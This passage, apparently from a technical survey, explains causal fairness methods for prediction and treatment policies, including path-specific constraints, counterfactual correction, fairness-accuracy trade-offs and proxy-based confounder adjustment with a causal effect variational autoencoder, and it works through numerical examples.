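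The loss of accuracy was much larger on the Adult income data, where they also counted the effect of sex through marital status as unfair. In the unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would have been 3.16 times as high if her sex had been male and her marital status what it would be for a man. Constraining this combined effect reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%, partly because the predictor had to average out marital status, education and work. Dropping sex as an input kept accuracy at 82% but did not remove the unfair effect. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have been right more often than the constrained one.

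A constraint also achieves little if the estimate of the effect is wrong. In a simulation with a true direct effect of about 3, Nabi and Shpitser deliberately used a wrong formula for the outcome and constrained the estimated effect to within 0.5 of zero. An estimator that did not depend on that formula still gave an effect of 3.07. They therefore recommend such estimators whenever the analyst chooses the outcome model for its predictive accuracy. These estimators require correct models of the attribute and the mediator.

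Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, tried to make the procedure easier and more accurate. They rewrote the outcome model so that the unfair effect appears as a single coefficient, which the analyst sets to zero before fitting the rest with standard software. This works whenever the unfair pathways include the direct one. They also trained on old and new applicants together, treating the new applicants' outcomes as missing data, and let the fit change the weight given to each person's baseline features. Their "hybrid" version uses these weights and does not average out the mediators.

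They compared the methods on 5,000 simulated people with a direct effect of 2.19:

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.999 |
| Original constrained method | 3.497 |
| Unfair effect as a single coefficient | 3.377 |
| Hybrid | 1.166 |
| Both changes together | 1.569 |

The hybrid method has more drawbacks than it seems to. Nabi and colleagues report near-zero direct effects, but these are effects in the fitted fair world. The fit can meet the constraint partly by giving some people more weight than others. Real applicants do not arrive in those proportions, so the direct effect among them could be larger. The method also requires retraining whenever a new applicant arrives.

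### Correcting the affected features

Chiappa and Gillam object that averaging out a mediator discards fair information along with the unfair. Our applicant's mark is 6 points better than we would expect for someone in her group, and an employer has good reason to want to know that. They keep this information by correcting the mark:

1. Infer her background term: e = 58 − 60 + 8 = 6.
2. Recompute the mark with A = 0: 60 + 6 = 66.
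3. Predict from the corrected mark, with A = 0 on the direct path as well: 10 + 0.5 × 66 = 43.

The analyst switches A only on the unfair arrows. If only the direct effect is unfair, the mark stays at 58 and the prediction is 39. If only the effect through the mark is unfair, the mark becomes 66, the direct penalty stays, and the prediction is 40. In a linear model, subtracting the unfair path-specific effect from the ordinary prediction gives the same results. When both effects are unfair, the prediction is 36 − (−7) = 43.

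Features further along a pathway need correcting too. Suppose the employer also uses an interview score L = 30 + 0.5M − 2A + e_L, where e_L is its background term, and considers the arrow from A to L fair. The analyst recomputes L from the corrected mark but keeps the −2A term, so the applicant's interview score rises by 4 points. Chiappa and Gillam use a case like this to show that Nabi and Shpitser's predictor has to average out L as well, even if the constraint leaves L's equation unchanged, because the observed score contains part of the unfair loss. They also criticise Kilbertus and colleagues' condition for avoiding proxy discrimination because it removes the unfair part of a mediator by cancelling the entire mediator out of the prediction.

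When every pathway is unfair, the corrected prediction is 40 + 0.5e, compared with 36.5 + 0.5e from Kusner and colleagues' procedure. Both rank applicants in the same order. But the correction raises the disadvantaged group to the advantaged group's level, while Kusner and colleagues' procedure moves each group 3.5 points towards the middle. An employer with a fixed pass mark would therefore hire more people using the correction.

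The correction also adds back the same 8 points for every member of the group. If poor schooling had taken 16 points from some members and none from others, the average would be right but most individual predictions would be wrong. Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to extend the idea to non-linear models, as a later section explains.

### Flipping the attribute in the input

A much simpler method needs no causal model at all. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, run a trained classifier f twice on the same features x, once with each value of the attribute, and average the results:

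prediction = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

They call the second run counterfactual, but acknowledge that they use the word only in an operational sense. The features don't change, so the method removes only the direct use of the attribute and keeps every effect through a mediator. In our example it gives 8.5 + 0.5M, which still puts the applicant 4 points lower than if she had not belonged to the group.

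This is how the methods treat her and an applicant outside the group with the same background term:

| Method | A = 1, M = 58 | A = 0, M = 66 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 36 | 43 | 7 |
| Attribute deleted | 37.7 | 42.5 | 4.8 |
| Attribute flipped and averaged | 37.5 | 41.5 | 4 |
| Background terms only | 39.5 | 39.5 | 0 |
| Constraint, with the mark averaged out | 36.5 | 36.5 | 0 |
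| Corrected features | 43 | 43 | 0 |

Arévalo and Oliva prove that their method produces equal average predictions if the features are independent of the attribute, in which case the attribute has no effects through mediators to begin with. They tested the method with three kinds of classifier on Adult, COMPAS and a German credit dataset. Accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original, and the gap in selection rates fell by at most 38%.

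They also write that the method "cannot introduce new fairness violations", which is wrong. In Kusner and colleagues' example, the insurer can measure aggression as X − A, where X is the preference for red cars, and a price based on X − A is fair. Averaging over both values of A replaces X − A with X − 0.5, so members of the group that likes red cars pay more than equally aggressive drivers outside it.

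### Why equal average predictions are not enough

Many older methods train the most accurate predictor they can while requiring both groups to have the same average prediction. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim prove a Fair Prediction Theorem for linear models that fit the standard fairness model, with coefficients drawn at random between −1 and 1. With probability one, the most accurate predictor with equal group averages still has a direct, an indirect or a spurious effect.

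The theorem also establishes that, for any number of confounders and mediators, there is a threshold such that at most a quarter of the models have all three effects within it. It gives no size for this threshold, so the remaining effects could be small.

In our example, the best predictor with equal averages is 6.5 + 0.5M + 4A. It adds 4 points for members of the group, which offsets the 4 points they lose through the mark. This is also the counterfactually fair predictor 36.5 + 0.5e, written in terms of M and A. The theorem's standard is therefore stricter than counterfactual fairness, under which effects can cancel. A linear predictor could meet the stricter standard here only by ignoring both the mark and the attribute.

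Cancellation is more troubling when it involves a confounder. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a firm that hires accountants using a test. Older candidates do better on it, and women do better than men of the same age. Women tend to leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger. The indirect effect of sex and the spurious effect of age are 14 percentage points each, in opposite directions, so the firm hires men and women at the same rate. This cancellation may be acceptable if women leave for better careers, but not if something drives them out.

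The researchers also applied three standard methods to COMPAS: reweighting the training data, constraining the training, and adjusting the decisions afterwards. All three greatly reduced the gap between white and non-white defendants but did not necessarily remove the separate effects.

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) proposes constraining each effect separately. Effects along unfair pathways must be zero, and effects along the other pathways must be the same for the prediction as for the actual outcome. The second requirement prevents the effect through the mark from growing, as it did from −4 to −4.8 when we deleted A. If only the direct effect is unfair, the weight on the mark has to stay at 0.5.

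### The cost in accuracy

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much accuracy is lost under each of these constraints. They train a neural network for every combination of effects to remove, and record how much the error rises and the gap between groups shrinks as each effect is removed. These changes depend on which other effects have already been removed, so they average over all six possible orders. Dividing the reduction in the gap by the rise in error shows which removals narrow the gap most per unit of added error.

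For COMPAS, removing the indirect effect lowered the model's score by about 12% on a standard measure of how well it ranks people by risk, and reduced the racial gap by 5%. Removing the spurious effect lowered the score by 6% and the gap by 3%, which is slightly less performance lost for each point of reduction in the gap. The direct effect had almost no influence on the predictions. In a dataset on credit-card default, removing the indirect effect of sex lowered the score by 5% and the gap by 1.5%, while the other two effects were already close to zero. For the salaries of US government employees, removing the direct effect of sex reduced predictive performance the least.

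Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, though they acknowledge that others disagree. In 2021, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani found negligible trade-offs in public-policy applications, and some researchers have argued that there need not be any. Much of the disagreement is about how fairness is defined. Equalised odds permits a perfect predictor, so a good model may lose little accuracy by satisfying it. But if the outcome is biased, a perfect predictor reproduces the bias and so fails any definition that prohibits it.

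Part of the measured loss of accuracy also comes from not allowing the direct and indirect effects to cancel each other. In our example, the counterfactually fair predictor raises the mean squared error by 12.25. Setting the two effects to zero separately raises it by 23.25, because the predictor can no longer use the mark to infer e.

A larger problem is that all these errors measure distance from recorded outcomes. If the corrected prediction for our applicant is 43 and her supervisor rates her at 36, this counts as an error of 7 points. If the supervisor is prejudiced, that difference is what the employer wanted to remove. But if Y is loan default, the lender loses money whatever caused the default.

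### Policies that almost everyone would vote against

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) make a more fundamental objection in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They consider a college with limited places that knows each applicant's race and test score. Its stakeholders all want more graduates but disagree about how much weight, if any, to give diversity. They prove that a policy satisfying any of several causal definitions of fairness is almost always strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that the college could adopt another policy that every stakeholder would prefer.

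The result covers counterfactual and path-specific fairness, as well as definitions based on the effects of the decision itself. One such definition requires the college to admit the same proportion of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who would not.

A hypothetical college fills 100 places by lottery, which is counterfactually fair. Two racial groups have 100 applicants each. In each group, half are strong applicants with an 80% chance of graduating if admitted, and half are weaker applicants with a 40% chance. The lottery admits about 50 people from each group, and about 60 of the 100 admitted graduate. The college could instead admit all 50 strong applicants and 5 weaker ones from the underrepresented group, and 45 strong applicants from the other. About 78 would graduate, and the class would be more diverse.

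Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that one prominent definition forces the college to use such a lottery, admitting everyone with the same probability. We can see how this happens with counterfactual fairness. A policy gives each combination of race and score a chance of admission, which must equal the average chance that applicants with that combination would have had as members of the other race. For the combination with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if no chance in it is lower. If these applicants might have had any score as members of the other race, then everyone of that race must have the same highest chance. Applying the same argument to that race extends the result to all applicants.

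This argument requires uncertainty about the score a person would have had. In our employer's model, we know exactly what each applicant's mark would have been, and 36.5 + 0.5e is counterfactually fair without being a lottery. But this certainty comes from the assumed equations, and no data could confirm it.

"Almost always" means for all but a vanishingly rare set of possible applicant distributions. The theorem shows that a better policy exists, but not that it is much better. The definitions also require exact equality, whereas Nabi and Shpitser let the analyst tolerate a small effect.

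The result also assumes that stakeholders judge a policy by who is admitted and who graduates, so it does not apply to someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for race to affect a person's chances. The preferred alternative may be illegal. The college in our example did better by using a different standard for each race, which the US Supreme Court has barred most American colleges from doing since 2023.

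## Estimating treatment effects when the protected attribute is a confounder

The predictors in the last section estimate an outcome but do not choose an action. Often we need to choose one, such as whether to train, visit or operate on someone. The action is the treatment T, and its result is the outcome Y. Predicting Y from past records is not enough for choosing T, because each record shows only the outcome under the treatment that person received.

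### Arrest records and where the police went

Madras and colleagues illustrate this with police deciding whether to send officers to a neighbourhood. A is the neighbourhood's majority race, T is whether officers are there on a given day, and Y is the number of arrests. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 50 drug offences a week, and the police detect 20% of offences where they patrol and 2% elsewhere. If they patrol only one of them, they record 10 offences there and 1 in the other. Police who follow a model that predicts these records will send officers back to the same neighbourhood, although they would detect 10 offences in whichever one they patrolled.

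In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this pattern in Oakland, California, by comparing police records of drug crime with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but two poor and largely non-white areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas around them. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, which sells predictive policing software, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. When they simulated officers finding 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions became increasingly concentrated on those places.

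The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions from a real deployment, and that PredPol defends its algorithm as free of race data. Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result does not depend on the drug-use estimates. According to a later news report in the AI Incident Database, PredPol's founders found that arrest rates for people of colour in Los Angeles were about the same with or without the software. We would expect this result if the software had learned to copy existing patrols, so it doesn't show that the software or the patrols were fair.

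### A confounder and a mediator in the same graph

The graph that Madras and colleagues use has arrows from the protected attribute A to the treatment T and the outcome Y, and from T to Y. Because A affects both T and Y, it confounds the effect of T on Y, and an analyst estimating that effect has to adjust for A. T also mediates part of the effect of A on Y. Adjusting for T would remove the part that runs through unequal treatment, so an analyst who wants the total effect of A must not adjust for T.

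They define three effects for a person with features x:

- The effect of T on Y is E[Y | do(T = 1), x, a] − E[Y | do(T = 0), x, a]. It tells us whether the treatment helps people like this one.
- The effect of A on T is E[T | do(A = 1), x] − E[T | do(A = 0), x]. It measures how far past decision-makers' choices depended on the attribute.
- The effect of A on Y is E[Y | do(A = 1), x] − E[Y | do(A = 0), x], with the treatment responding to A as it did in the past. It measures the disparity in results from unequal treatment and every other route together.

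For example, a job-training programme has records on 100 people from each of two groups, with no other features:

| | Treated | Of whom succeeded | Untreated | Of whom succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Group 1 | 20 | 8 (40%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| Both | 100 | 64 (64%) | 100 | 36 (36%) |

The raw comparison gives a treatment effect of 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. Within each group the effect is only 0.10, so adjusting for A gives 0.10. The other 0.18 arises because most treated people belong to group 0, whose members succeed more often with or without training. If a place on the programme costs 0.2 times the value of a success, we should train everyone according to the raw estimate, but nobody according to the adjusted one.

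The effect of A on T is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. Overall, 68% of group 0 and 32% of group 1 succeed, so the effect of A on Y is −0.36. Of this, −0.30 is direct, because group 1 does worse by that amount whether or not its members get the training. The remaining −0.60 × 0.10 = −0.06 runs through treatment. Someone who used the raw effect of 0.28 instead would attribute −0.17, nearly half of the gap, to unequal access to training, and would greatly overestimate how much equal access would narrow it.

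The 0.10 is a causal effect only under three conditions, which *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) states for treatment rules in general. The recorded outcome must be the one the person would have under the treatment they received (consistency). Among people with the same A and X, treatment must be independent of the outcomes they would have under each option (unconfoundedness). Everyone must also have had some chance of each treatment (positivity). Unconfoundedness fails if caseworkers also picked people for their motivation, which the data omit. If nobody in group 1 had received training, positivity would fail, and we could estimate the effect of training there only by assuming that it matched the effect in group 0. Estimating the effects of A also requires assuming that A shares no hidden cause with T or Y.

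### From effects to a treatment policy

A policy d assigns a treatment to each combination of features and protected attribute. Madras and colleagues choose, for each person, the treatment with the higher expected outcome. The value of a policy is the average outcome if everyone follows it, and under the three conditions we can estimate it from past data:

V(d) = E[ 1{T = d(X, A)} × Y / P(T | X, A) ]

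The indicator 1{…} keeps only people whose actual treatment matches the policy. Dividing by the probability of that treatment makes them also represent similar people who were treated differently. For a policy of training everyone, each success among the treated counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times in group 0 and 1/0.2 = 5 times in group 1. The weighted total is 70 + 40 = 110 successes among 200 people, or 55%. The same calculation for training nobody gives 45%.

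Ranking people by predicted success instead of by the effect of treatment can produce an unfair policy. This ranking gives all 100 places to group 0, whose members succeed 70% of the time after training, even though the training helps both groups equally. If the training instead raised group 1's success rate from 30% to 50%, group 0 would still get every place. There would then be 100 successes across both groups, compared with 110 if group 1 got the places.

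Errors in the estimates can also affect groups unequally. With so few people, each group's estimated effect has a standard error of about 0.12, which is larger than the effect. Suppose we train a group only if its estimated effect is positive. In about three samples out of ten, we would wrongly exclude exactly one of the groups. Madras and colleagues measure this kind of unfairness by the accuracy gap, the difference between groups in how often the policy picks the better treatment. They also calculate regret, which is how far the policy's value falls short of the best possible. Calculating either one exactly requires knowing each person's outcomes under both treatments, so in practice the outcomes have to be simulated.

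### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

Even with perfect estimates, someone has to decide what should be equal across groups. Chen and colleagues require treatment to be independent of the protected attribute, a version of demographic parity that other researchers call action fairness. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) considers unemployed citizens and foreigners who could attend vocational training or language courses. An action-fair policy would send similar proportions of each group to language courses, which makes little sense if mainly the foreigners need them.

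Equal treatment can also produce unequal results. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one demographic group in an entrepreneurship programme had a nearly 20% lower probability of securing an internship than another. They therefore add outcome fairness, which compares the groups' results under the policy. In our training example, treating everyone leaves a gap of 30 points. Treating only group 1 still leaves a gap of 20 points (40% against 60%), so no policy can equalise the outcomes.

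Bian and colleagues derive conditions for an outcome-fair policy to exist, which require the attribute to have only a moderate effect. If group 1's success rates were 65% with training and 55% without, we could train all of group 1 and half of group 0, and 65% of each group would succeed. But the groups would be treated unequally, and no policy could achieve both kinds of fairness. In such cases, they look for policies for which any gain in one kind of fairness would reduce the other. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) proposes a limit on how much better a person's outcome may be because of their protected attribute. In our original example, any limit below 20 points would exclude every policy.

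### Who benefits from treatment

*Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) defines the benefit of treatment as the increase it produces in the probability of a good outcome, given what the decision-maker knows about the person. Under the paper's criterion of benefit fairness, people with the same benefit must have the same chance of treatment, whatever their protected attribute. Everyone in the training example has a benefit of 0.10, so the past treatment rates of 80% and 20% violated this criterion.

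Benefit fairness still allows large gaps in treatment rates between groups. In the paper's main example, a hospital can operate on half of its cancer patients. Illness severity W runs from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by W/3 for both sexes. Average severity is 2/3 for men and 1/3 for women, because women are screened regularly and diagnosed earlier. The policy that saves the most lives operates on everyone with W above 1/2. It treats 75% of men and 25% of women, and this gap is entirely mediated by severity.

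Plečko and Bareinboim offer two remedies for a hospital that considers this route unfair. It can calculate the benefit each woman would have had with a man's severity, keeping her rank among women, and treat the patients with the highest adjusted benefit. Or it can set a maximum gap, here 20 points, and use a different cutoff for each sex. Their equations let us work out what each policy costs:

| Policy | Severity cutoff, men | Severity cutoff, women | Men treated | Women treated | Extra survivors per 1,000 patients |
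|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest benefit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 125 |
| Gap of at most 20 points | 0.63 | 0.37 | 60% | 40% | 122 |
| Adjusted benefit | 0.71 | 0.29 | 50% | 50% | 116 |

(Under the paper's own cutoff, the adjusted policy treats only 44% of each sex, which leaves part of the budget unused.) Equalizing treatment rates causes nine more deaths per 1,000 patients. The hospital would refuse surgery to a man with severity 0.70, who would gain 23 percentage points, and operate on a woman with severity 0.30, who would gain 10. This is hard to defend when women are less ill because screening works. The adjustment is easier to defend where a group gains less from treatment because of discrimination, such as worse aftercare.

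Another definition, principal fairness, requires equal treatment rates for the men and women whom surgery would save. The highest-benefit policy fails this test, since it treats 7/8 of such men and half of such women. But as with the coin-flip models earlier, the hospital could not identify these patients even with a randomised trial. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore prefer a criterion based on the average benefit, which the hospital can estimate from data.

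### Optimal policies with forbidden pathways

In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2018) extend the constrained approach of the last section to treatments. They distinguish bias already in the data from bias that a new decision rule would add. Their example is a child-abuse hotline whose staff decide whether to send a caseworker. Race should not affect that decision directly, or affect whether a child is taken from the family. An effect of race through behaviour that predicts abuse may be acceptable.

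Their method has three steps:

1. Fit models of the protected attribute and the acceptable mediators, constrained so that the estimated unfair effects on treatment and outcome are close to zero.
2. Estimate how the outcome depends on the treatment and all the features.
3. For each new case, average over the attribute and the mediators using the constrained models, and choose the treatment with the best expected outcome.

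As in prediction, the averaging means that the hotline can't use a family's own values of the mediators, even though it considers them legitimate.

In a simulation with 5,000 people and two successive treatments, the average outcome was 4.82 under past decisions, 7.22 under the best unconstrained policy and 6.10 under the fair one. The researchers also used COMPAS data on 5,278 defendants, assuming that a score of 7 or more led to detention. They valued releasing someone who does not reoffend at 1, detaining anyone at −1, and releasing someone who does reoffend at −θ. The best unconstrained policy therefore detains people whose probability of reoffending exceeds 2/(1 + θ), which is 67% for θ = 2 and 50% for θ = 3. For θ between 2 and 3, the fair and unconstrained policies both detained fewer people than the score cutoff would, and above θ = 3 both detained more. The fair policy narrowed the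 racial gap for most values of θ but did not close it.

Nabi and colleagues state that their constraints hold for any treatment rule, which is too strong. If a rule treated only group 0, A would directly affect T however we modelled the attribute and the mediators. Their own rules avoid this by ignoring A, but A can still affect the outcome. In the training example, group 1 succeeds 30 percentage points less often with or without treatment, and no treatment rule can change that. Yet their estimate of the effect can be zero. The estimator divides each group's successes, as a share of all 200 people, by the group's modelled share of the population. If the constrained model puts group 1 at 32% of the population instead of half, the estimate is 0.16/0.32 − 0.34/0.68 = 0, although the actual success rates are unchanged.

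*Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) criticizes the method for relying on an imagined change in the protected attribute. It instead studies how much the available actions can reduce differences in outcomes.

### Learning while treating people

A decision-maker who is still treating people can try different actions and learn from the results. In this setting, called a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly sees a person's features, chooses an action, and observes only that action's result. In *Minimax Optimal Regret for Causal Logistic Bandits with Counterfactual Fairness* (2026), Huh, Bae and Lee add a fairness constraint. An action is fair to a person if its expected result is within a tolerance τ of what it would have been with their protected attribute switched, a counterfactual the learner never observes.

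Without further assumptions, no amount of experience solves the problem. Huh and colleagues prove this with two possible worlds and a tolerance of 1/8:

| | Observed success rate, both worlds | With attribute switched, world 1 | With attribute switched, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| Action 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In world 1, both actions are fair and the learner should choose action 1. In world 2, action 1 is unfair and the learner should choose action 2. The two worlds produce identical data, so every learner has an average loss of at least 1/8 per decision in at least one of them, counting lost successes and excess unfairness together.

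The researchers avoid this problem by assuming that the same unknown weights turn a person's actual features and their switched features into a probability of success. They can then use other people's results to estimate what the switch would do, provided that the observed features, pooled over all actions, vary in every direction. Their algorithm first picks actions at random to estimate the weights, then chooses the most promising action that the data have not shown to be unfair. Over n decisions, the total loss grows roughly as n^(2/3), so making eight times as many decisions roughly halves the average loss per decision. The researchers prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

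In simulations of 10,000 decisions, the algorithm violated the constraint less than three earlier methods did. But Huh and colleagues used much smaller constants than those in the proof, so the guarantee does not cover these results. With the proof's constants, the random phase would have lasted for the whole main synthetic experiment. The guarantee also requires a known causal model that gives the features each person would have if their protected attribute were switched, and at least one fair action for practically every person. In the training example, switching the attribute changes the success rate by 0.30 with or without training, so no action is fair at any tolerance below 0.30.

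## Inferring unmeasured confounders with a variational autoencoder

The treatment effects in the last section are correct only if the data include every confounder, and often they don't. Socioeconomic status, for example, can affect both the medicine a patient gets and the patient's health, but hospitals rarely measure it. They may record a postcode, a job title or last year's income instead. Each of these is a proxy measurement, an observed, noisy sign of an unmeasured confounder. (Kilbertus and colleagues used "proxy" for something else, a stand-in for the protected attribute such as a first name.)

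### Two noisy measurements of the same confounder

It is tempting to adjust for the proxies as if they were the confounder itself. A linear model shows how far this falls short. Let Z be unmeasured socioeconomic status, X₁ and X₂ two proxies for it, T the treatment and Y the outcome:

X₁ = Z + U₁

X₂ = Z + U₂

T = Z + U_T

Y = 2Z + 0.5T + U_Y

Z and the background terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The true effect of T on Y is 0.5.

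A regression of Y on T alone estimates the effect as Cov(T, Y)/Var(T). The variance of T is 1 + 1 = 2, and its covariance with Y is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, so the estimate is 1.5, three times the true effect. Adjusting for X₁ lowers it to 1.17, and adjusting for both proxies lowers it to 1.0. Even ten proxies of this quality would leave an estimate of 0.67, because averaging noisy measurements reduces the noise without eliminating it.

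Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derived conditions under which proxies are enough to remove the bias completely. For the linear case with normally distributed variables, Rissanen and Marttinen (2021), in *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation*, give this formula for the effect:

[Cov(T, Y) Cov(X₁, X₂) − Cov(X₂, Y) Cov(X₁, T)] / [Var(T) Cov(X₁, X₂) − Cov(X₁, T) Cov(X₂, T)]

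The proxies have a covariance of 1 with each other and with T, and X₂ has a covariance of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 with Y. The formula, which uses only observed variables, therefore gives (3 × 1 − 2.5 × 1)/(2 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 0.5, the true effect.

This is the ordinary regression formula for adjusting for X₁, except that X₂ replaces one of the two copies of X₁ in each product. The ordinary formula contains the variance of X₁, which is 2, and half of that variance is noise. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is 1, because they share only Z.

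The correction fails if the errors in the two proxies are correlated. Suppose both proxies come from the same form, and people who exaggerate their income also exaggerate their job title. If this adds 0.5 to the covariance of X₁ and X₂, the formula gives (4.5 − 2.5)/(3 − 1) = 1.0, no better than ordinary adjustment. An analyst could not detect the mistake from the data, because a model with independent errors and an effect of 1.0 fits them equally well.

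### Proxies for a yes-or-no confounder

The same idea works without a linear model, as shown by an example adapted from the appendix of *Causal Effect Inference with Deep Latent-Variable Models* (Louizos, Shalit and colleagues, 2017). A remedial course raises the grades of every poor student who takes it and of no rich student. Half of all students are poor, but only 20% of poor students take the course, compared with 80% of rich students. So only 20% of the students on the course improve, although 50% of all students would improve if everyone took it.

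The school doesn't record who is poor, but it has a survey question that correctly classifies 80% of poor students and 80% of rich students. Among the students on the course, 50% of those classified as poor improve, compared with 6% of those classified as rich. The question classifies half of all students as poor, so adjusting for it gives an average of 28%, still far below 50%.

If the school knows the question's error rate, it can correct for the errors. The question classifies 32% of the students on the course as poor. With 20% of answers wrong in each group, the true share must be (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 20%. Applying the same correction to each combination of treatment and outcome recovers the full table, including the unmeasured confounder. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012) calls this effect restoration. Pearl warns that noisy measurements make the estimate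 much more variable, and that using the wrong error rate biases it regardless of sample size.

If we don't know the error rate, we can use a second survey question instead. Suppose it is also right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Among the students on the course whose answers to the first question indicate that they are poor, half give answers to the second question that indicate the same. This is the same share as in the whole school, so the subgroup must have the same mix of rich and poor as the school, and its improvement rate of 50% is the answer we want. Usually no single subgroup matches the whole population, so we take a weighted average of the subgroups' outcomes, choosing the weights so that the second question's answers match those of the whole population.

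*Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) proves that this works for any confounder with a limited number of categories, as long as the proxies have at least as many categories and are sufficiently correlated with each other within each treatment group. We can check that correlation in the data. The result also allows one proxy to affect the treatment directly and the other to affect the outcome directly, but neither may do both, since it would then be a confounder itself.

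Despite these results, *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) reports that applied researchers still seldom use such methods. One difficulty is knowing what kind of variable the confounder is. Socioeconomic status could be a single scale, a few categories, or a combination of wealth and education. Louizos and his co-authors wanted a method that could handle dozens of proxies without making them choose among these in advance, so they used a variational autoencoder.

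### How a variational autoencoder works

A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each person's data x as the product of a latent variable z that nobody observed. It has three parts:

- The prior, p(z), is the distribution of z before we know anything about the person. It is normally a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension.
- The decoder, p(x | z), is a neural network that takes a value of z and gives a distribution for the data, such as a mean income and a probability for each type of job.
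- The encoder, q(z | x), is a neural network that works in the opposite direction. It takes a person's data and gives a mean and a variance for their z.

In principle the encoder is unnecessary, because Bayes' rule gives the exact distribution of z for each person, called the posterior:

p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x), where p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

The integral over all possible z has no simple solution when the decoder is a neural network, and adding up the values on a grid takes too long. With 20 latent dimensions and ten grid points in each, we would have to run the decoder 10²⁰ times per person. In *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, Kingma and Welling (2013) instead train the encoder to approximate the posterior while training the decoder. They use the same encoder for everyone, whereas older variational methods fitted a separate distribution for each person. In *An Introduction to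 Variational Autoencoders*, Kingma and Welling (2019) call sharing one encoder in this way amortized inference.

The two networks share one objective, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high if the decoder gives the person's actual data a high probability when z is drawn from the encoder. The second term penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior. It does this by subtracting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical.

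For example, take a single proxy X₁ = Z + U₁ as in the linear model, and a person with X₁ = 2. This case is simple enough to solve exactly. The posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5, and log p(x) is −2.27. The table compares it with two worse encoders:

| Encoder's distribution for z | Reconstruction | KL divergence | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 (ignores the data) | −3.42 | 0 | −3.42 |
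| Mean 2, variance 0.01 (copies the data) | −0.92 | 3.81 | −4.73 |
| Mean 1, variance 0.5 (exact posterior) | −1.67 | 0.60 | −2.27 |

An encoder that copies the data reconstructs it best, but the second term of the ELBO penalizes its confidence. The ELBO equals log p(x) when the encoder's distribution matches the exact posterior, and is otherwise lower by the KL divergence between the two. Raising the ELBO therefore makes the model fit the data better, brings the encoder closer to the posterior, or does both.

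Training changes the weights of both networks in small steps, each in the direction that raises the ELBO. To find that direction for the encoder, we need to know how a draw of z would change if its mean μ or standard deviation σ changed slightly, and a random draw gives no answer. Kingma and Welling solve this by reparameterization. They draw a number ε from a standard normal distribution and compute

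z = μ + σε.

With μ = 1, σ = 0.7 and ε = 0.5, z is 1.35. For the same ε, increasing μ by 0.1 increases z by 0.1, and increasing σ by 0.1 increases z by 0.05. Ordinary calculus can be used to find these effects because all the randomness is in ε, which does not depend on the encoder. They found that one draw of ε per person was enough if each training step used about 100 people.

### The causal effect VAE

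An ordinary VAE finds latent variables that explain the data, but it doesn't distinguish the treatment and outcome from other variables. Louizos and colleagues added this distinction in the causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE). Its graph has arrows from the latent variable Z to the proxies X, the treatment T and the outcome Y, and one from T to Y. In their example, Z is socioeconomic status, X is income and place of residence, T is a medicine and Y is death.

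The decoder follows the graph, with a separate factor for each observed variable:

p(x, t, y | z) = p(x | z) p(t | z) p(y | t, z)

For the last factor, one network predicts the outcome with treatment and another predicts it without. The encoder receives x, t and y, since all three carry information about z. In the linear model, someone with a high T probably has a high Z even if their proxies are average. The ELBO becomes

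E_q[log p(x | z) + log p(t | z) + log p(y | t, z)] − KL(q(z | x, t, y) ‖ p(z)).

After training, the average effect comes from the decoder and the prior:

p(y | do(t)) = ∫ p(y | t, z) p(z) dz

We draw many values of z from the prior, compute the expected outcome for each with T set to 1 and then to 0, and average the differences. Drawing z from the prior removes the confounding because both treatments are compared over the same distribution of z.

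To estimate the effect for one person, we replace p(z) with p(z | x). But the encoder also uses the treatment t and outcome y, which new people don't have yet. Louizos and colleagues therefore train two more networks, one to predict t from x and one to predict y from x and t, and average the encoder's results over these predictions.

### When the effects are recoverable

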